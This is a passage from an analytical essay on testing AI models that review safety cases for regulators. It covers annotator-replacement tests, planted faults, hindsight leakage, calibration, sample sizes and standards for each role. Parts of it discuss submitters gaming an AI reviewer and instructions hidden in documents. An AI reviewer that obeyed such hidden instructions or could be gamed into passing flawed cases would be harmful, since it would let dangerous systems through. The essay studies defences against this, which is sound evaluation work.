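That ceiling assumes that whatever human reviewers have in common is correct. Suppose instead that only 0.24 of the 0.34 comes from the quality of the documents, and the other 0.10 comes from a liking for confident writing that all the reviewers share. One AI reviewer scores on quality alone, and another has picked up the human bias as well. Their correlations with people would be:

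| Compared with | Quality only | Quality plus the human bias |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| The average of three people | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| The average of a very large panel | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The reviewer that shares the panel's bias does better every time, and its lead grows with the size of the panel, because averaging the panel's judgments removes individual noise but keeps the shared bias. A regulator that trained a model on some of its past decisions and tested it on others would be selecting for any bias those decisions share.

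### Replacing one member of a panel

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) sets a more useful target by testing whether a model could replace one person on a panel. At least three people judge the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out each person in turn and check, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others.

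Suppose three experts each judge 100 safety cases. The model agrees with experts B and C at least as well as expert A does on 78 cases, and A does at least as well as the model on 84. A is ahead by 6 cases in 100, or 0.06. The model can still win, because the test allows it a deficit for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts. With 100 cases, a deficit of 0.06 is far enough below 0.2 to count as a win over A. The model passes if it wins against at least half the experts, after a correction for running several tests.

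The recommended allowance is smaller for less expert people, at 0.1 for crowd workers, because their time is cheaper. That is reasonable for labelling restaurant reviews but seems backwards for safety review, where experts are expensive partly because mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues do say that the seriousness of mistakes should affect the choice, and that high-stakes fields can require a model to beat more than half the panel.

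A bigger limitation is that, by a theorem in the same paper, the ideal judge under this test always predicts the majority vote on verdicts such as accept or reject. It would therefore side against a lone expert who had spotted a real fault.

The result can also mislead when human reviewers give most items the same verdict. In one dataset, people rated the consistency of computer-written summaries and gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model that had done badly on most other tasks, did at least as well as a randomly chosen person 87% of the time, because it also gave mostly top marks. The other models gave the top mark only about 30% of the time and did at least as well as a randomly chosen person around 45% of the time. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the items to correct for this. If a regulator approves nearly everything, its test of an AI reviewer would need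 that correction, because otherwise a model that approves everything could pass.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the idea for panels whose members change from item to item, as a regulator's would. They repeatedly draw three human verdicts for each item, replace one with the model's, and check that agreement falls by no more than a tenth of the existing disagreement. If the people's agreement is 0.34, for example, their disagreement is 0.66, so agreement may fall by 0.066. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and 47% of the pairings passed when each model used its best instructions.

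One of those datasets had known right answers. Of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but the task was naming what was in a picture, and people were right 94% of the time, so agreeing with them was nearly the same as being right.

The test is unreliable when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Individual journal reviewers would fall short of that, with a mean of 0.17 on kappa, a closely related measure.

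Passing the test justifies using the model in place of one more reviewer from the same pool, on the same kind of document. It doesn't show that the reviewers are right, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the people and the model limits every test of this kind. Passing also doesn't justify replacing the whole panel, because every comparison in the test depends on the other members' verdicts.

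### Why a confidence score can't be the answer key

A regulator that doubts its experts might prefer to compare the AI's verdict with a calculation of how much confidence the argument deserves. Engineers have proposed many methods for this, most of which put a number on each piece of evidence and combine the numbers, step by step, into a figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such methods for NASA and found examples where nine gave implausible results.

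In one example with 21 hazards, the method scored the support for the top safety claim at 0.801 when the evidence about every hazard was good. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence about one hazard to strongly indicate danger. The score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad. Finally, they relabelled the first 19 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079.

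Another method's result hardly depended on the quality of the hazard analysis. When confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards dropped from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe dropped from 90% to 86%.

Graydon and Holloway took their weights from each method's own worked examples, and a defender could argue for better ones. But they found no trustworthy source for such weights. They also accept that a method with a few absurd results might be accurate on average, although nobody had shown that any of these methods was. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, are more willing to use probabilities, for arguments that are already logically sound. They still conclude that no single number can capture confidence in a safety case, partly because it would hide remaining doubts.

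These methods therefore can't show that an AI reviewer is right when it reports "87% confidence in safety". Graydon and Holloway's suggestions for testing the methods are more useful, and they suit AI reviewers well. For instance, different but acceptable safety cases for the same system should get similar results. A regulator could have five engineers each write a safety case for the barrier from the same records, then check how much the AI's verdict varies with the writer. Repeated assessments should also agree, although a method that always reports medium confidence would pass that test.

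### Tests with a known answer

Planting faults is the most practical way to test a reviewer because the tester knows exactly what is wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues used a good design to copy, giving each reviewer four versions of a paper, one clean and three with up to four errors each. This kept any version from having a suspicious number of mistakes, and the clean one could reveal false alarms. With safety cases, the tester should also alter the supporting records, so that a reviewer can find some faults only by opening those records.

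Errors planted to test a reviewer can be trivial to spot if inserting them leaves traces. *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 inserted errors that each undermine a paper's main claims, describes how hard such traces are to avoid. *Tampered ML* uses a simpler format, in which a model sees two short, closely matched experimental designs and picks the sounder one. This isolates judgement about method, but a regulator never receives a sound copy to compare with the flawed one.

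Planted faults may also differ from the ones engineers make. Litvak calls this the most important limitation of such tests, since nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. One could estimate how common each kind is by counting the errors AI reviewers find and correcting for how often they miss that kind. This fails for kinds they never find, which may include some kinds of omission.

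Old safety cases for systems that later failed contain real faults, and an inquiry has often identified them, but a model tested on these cases has probably been trained on the inquiry's findings. Any current model, for example, is likely to have been trained on accounts of what happened to the Nimrod.

Research on forecasting shows how much a little knowledge of the outcome can help. Forecasters often test models on past events, whose outcomes the models may remember. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) worked out that if memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the squared error shrinks to (1 − w)² of what it would have been without the memory. With w = 0.5, the model gets 75% of the error reduction that full memory would give, and with w = 0.3 it gets 51%.

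Comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training data ended doesn't reliably show whether it memorised the answers. Four of the five models that Zhang and Stadie tested did better on questions closer to their training data, which made them appear to have memorised answers that nobody could have known until after their training. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate memory from skill. An outside reference, such as an older model whose training ended before any of the events, can separate them, but this requires many dated cases, and few systems with a published safety case have failed.

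Telling the model to ignore later events isn't enough either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from after a given day. Training helps more, and *TEMPO* (2026) reports that it cut this kind of leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on tasks such as predicting legal outcomes.

When tested on an old safety case, a model could guess that there had been an accident even if it has no memory of one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how choosing questions with hindsight can leak the answers, and a reviewer given a 20-year-old aircraft safety case could reasonably suspect that it was chosen because of an accident. The test set should include equally old systems that never had an accident. Scoring should also count whether the reviewer finds the specific fault, since a system can fail through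 bad luck, and a reviewer that rejects everything would be marked right on every case that ended in an accident. The best past cases to use are those whose failures became public after the model's training ended.

An adjudicated fault list avoids both artificial faults and hindsight. Experts examine a real document, argue about each possible fault and agree on which ones hold. The closest example in safety work seems to be the set in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026). It contains 171 AI-generated objections, called defeaters, to two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One objection is that the collider's argument relies entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam loss. People checked each objection individually, so the set can show how many of a model's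 objections are valid, but not which faults the model missed, because every objection in it came from a model.

Human reviewers' lists of faults are incomplete too. Greenwell's two reviewers found 14 faults in one airspace argument and probably missed about six. If an AI reviewer found one of those six, that finding would be counted as a false alarm unless someone checked the objection.

A paired framing test gives the reviewer two versions of a document that present the same evidence in different ways. The tester doesn't need a list of the document's faults, because the verdict should be the same for both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have failed badly, since about 24% of its decisions on machine-learning papers depended on whether the writing was confident or cautious. A reviewer that rejects everything would pass, so the tester should also add a serious fault to some of the documents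 and check that the verdict changes. These tests cover only the kinds of framing that somebody thought to try.

### Stated probabilities

Calibration matters if a regulator wants to use the reviewer's confidence to decide which documents need a closer look. If a well-calibrated reviewer assigns each of 100 documents a 20% chance of containing a serious fault, about 20 of them will contain one.

Current models vary a lot in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers but was correct about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models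 weren't always better. Two models beat the human tester.

A well-calibrated reviewer can still be useless. If 10% of documents have a serious fault, a reviewer that gives every document a 10% chance of having one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the regulator find the faulty ones.

A reviewer's calibration also depends on the mix of documents. Suppose a reviewer is calibrated on a test set where half the documents are flawed, and it gives one document an 80% chance of being flawed, or odds of 4 to 1. In a workload where only 10% are flawed, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of even, so the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. A regulator that relied on the 80% figure would reject many sound documents.

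*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may not carry over to specialised fields, and that people may trust a precise figure too much even when calibration is good on average. In most safety reviews, the AI should probably explain its doubt rather than give a percentage.

### How many flawed cases a test needs

Suppose a regulator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an AI reviewer misses fewer than 5% of serious faults. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of reviewing n flawed cases without a miss would be 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 0.05 at n = 59, so the reviewer has to catch the fault in all 59 cases.

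If an AI reviewer catches the faults in 59 out of 59 flawed cases, a regulator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults. A reviewer that catches 80% of faults has about two chances in a million of passing this test. However, an excellent reviewer that misses only 1% would also fail 45% of the time, because a single miss is enough to fail. A larger test is fairer. With 124 flawed cases, the regulator can allow two misses and still have 95% confidence, and the excellent reviewer would pass 87% of the time. Stricter standards require many more cases. At the same confidence, showing a miss rate under 1% takes 299 cases with no misses, and showing one under 0.1% takes 2,995.

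The 59 cases have to be independent examples of the faults the regulator cares about. Catching 59 arithmetic mistakes doesn't show that a reviewer can catch omissions, so testing four kinds of fault separately takes at least 236 cases. Planting several faults in copies of the same document saves effort, but a reviewer that misunderstands the document may miss them all. The test also needs sound documents to measure false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

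Frontier AI companies have published only a handful of safety cases, so testers would have to plant faults in those or write realistic new ones. This is slow, but the effort may still be small compared with the harm of learning a reviewer's miss rate from accidents.

### What gets through

Catch rates don't tell a regulator how many of its approvals are wrong. That also depends on how many submissions are flawed. If a share f of submissions has a serious fault, and the reviewer catches a share c of those and passes a share s of the sound ones, the flawed share of everything it passes is

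f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)s].

If 100 of 1,000 submissions have a serious fault, a reviewer that catches 80% of the flawed ones and passes 90% of the sound ones approves 20 flawed submissions and 810 sound ones. Flawed submissions make up 2.4% of its approvals (20/830). If submitters learn to game the reviewer and its catch rate halves to 40%, it approves 60 flawed submissions and their share rises to 6.9% (60/870). Without any review, the share would be 10%.

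The regulator would have trouble noticing the change, because its overall approval rate would rise only from 83% to 87%, and better submissions could easily explain that. A regulator can detect gaming by mixing documents with planted faults into the normal work and tracking how many the reviewer catches, much as airport security managers send fake weapons through the scanners.

The reviewer also rejects 90 sound documents, which is more than half of its 170 rejections before any gaming. People who know that most rejections are mistakes may start to overrule them by habit, so a high false-alarm rate can cause false acceptances too.

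### A standard for each job

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that scales the evidence an AI model needs to the job it does. The guidance covers models that companies use to support drug submissions. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, it rates a model's risk by the model's influence compared with other evidence and by the consequence of a wrong decision. BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* gives an example that the FDA rates high on both, in which a model alone decides whether patients at risk of a life-threatening side effect stay in hospital or go home. An AI reviewer that alone decided whether to accept a safety case would get the same rating.

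Applied to the four jobs an AI reviewer could have, the principle might give these standards:

| Job | Error rates | Resistance to gaming | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist aid | Misses under 5% of the items on its list | Ignores instructions hidden in the document | Rerun a small fixed test |
| Fault-finder | People find more serious faults with it than without it, and at least half of its serious objections hold up | Still adds faults when the submitter has already used the same model | Compare old and new versions on the same planted faults |
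| Panel member | Passes the alternative annotator test and lowers the panel's false acceptances | Changes under 5% of its verdicts in paired framing tests | Retest before its next vote |
| Sole gatekeeper | Misses under 5% of serious faults of each kind and passes at least 90% of sound documents | Meets the same limits after a hired team has tried to get flawed documents past it | Retest on unseen cases, with people deciding in the meantime |

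Only the annotator test comes from a published proposal. The other entries, including every percentage, are inferences, and a regulator could reasonably choose stricter requirements. If 10% of submissions had a serious fault, the gatekeeper's limits would mean that about 0.6% of approved documents had one. That might be tolerable for level-crossing barriers but far too high for a system that could kill thousands of people.

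An AI tool that only points out faults doesn't need a minimum catch rate, because a person reads the whole document anyway. Its value depends on whether it catches faults that people miss, so a tool that catches 40% of serious faults could be very useful, while one that catches 80% could add nothing. The regulator can measure what the tool adds by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers.

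Tools don't always fit into one job. Slides from the NRC describe a "Technical Reviewer Companion" and a prompt that has a model sort the sections of a reactor licence application into three bins under the agency's graded approach to review. If the bin determines how closely anyone reads a section, a wrong choice could let a serious fault through without a model approving anything. In that case, the regulator should hold the sorting tool to a standard closer to the gatekeeper's for the sections it assigns to the lightest review.

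An AI reviewer has to be retested after model updates because these can change both the quality of a model's answers and its calibration, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes. Users may not be able to tell that a model has been updated. In Litvak's test, for example, several of the model names referred to whatever version the provider was currently running. A regulator should insist on a fixed version and treat any change to the reviewer's instructions or tools as an update too, given how much instructions alone have changed catch rates.

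Each retest also risks exposing the test cases. If a company hosts the reviewer on its own computers, the test documents pass through them, and that company may be one of those under review. When the reviewer is used as a gatekeeper, the regulator should hold its own copy of the model and run the test itself. This recommendation is another inference, and it may be hard to follow with the best closed models. An open-weight model would make it easy, but it would be a somewhat weaker reviewer, and every submitter could download it too.

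Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish with a written "sentencing statement" that explains their understanding of the system and its problems, their assessment of the case and their decision about deployment. The file on an AI review should include such a statement, and should add the model version, its instructions, the documents it opened and every serious objection it raised, with the name of whoever dismissed each objection and the reason. These additions are inferences from the experiments in which reviewers raised a concern and then ignored it.

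The sentencing statement is also a good test of accountability. An official who used an AI to find faults can write one honestly, but an official who signs whatever an AI gatekeeper recommends can't, because they have no understanding of the system to describe. Haddon-Cave could name the people who had signed off the Nimrod safety case and criticise each of them for what they had failed to read. An inquiry into a model's mistake would need someone to hold responsible for choosing the model, testing it and keeping it in use, so the regulator should appoint that person before the first decision.

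### As good as people, or better?

There is a strong case for asking only that an AI reviewer be no worse than today's panels. A regulator has to compare it with the alternative, which is often review by a tired expert with two hours to spare, or no review at all. Suppose a human panel catches a third of flawed documents, roughly the share of major errors that medical-journal reviewers caught, and passes 90% of sound ones. If 10% of submissions are flawed, 7.6% of the panel's approvals would be flawed. The AI reviewer in the earlier calculation does better, even after gaming halves its catch rate. Rejecting it for failing a 59-case test that no human panel has taken would mean approving a larger number of dangerous systems.

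Copies of one AI model make the same mistakes, whereas the mistakes of different human panels are at least partly independent. Suppose ten regulators review the same flawed system, each using a human panel with a 30% chance of missing the fault. If the panels are fully independent, three will miss it on average, but the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If all ten regulators instead use the same AI model, which has a 10% chance of missing the fault, the average number of misses falls to one, but the chance that all ten miss it rises to 10%. That chance matters because one regulator's objection can alert the other nine.

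The example overstates the advantage of human panels, since panels in different countries have similar training and may read the same persuasive summary. If every human panel missed the same tenth of faults, that advantage would disappear, though people would still be harder to game.

"No worse than people" therefore seems the right standard for a checklist aid or fault-finder, because a person can still correct its mistakes. It is too lenient for a gatekeeper, or for a panel member if most panels use the same model. The standard should be stricter the more decisions depend on a single model, and regulators could limit that number by agreeing to use different models.

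Either standard requires knowing how well people do, and no one seems to have tested a safety panel on planted faults. Barrett's team took about four person-months to review one safety case, so a thorough test with 59 such reviews would take nearly 20 person-years. Regulators could start by giving 20-page extracts and their supporting records to their own staff and several AI reviewers, with the same access to the evidence for both.
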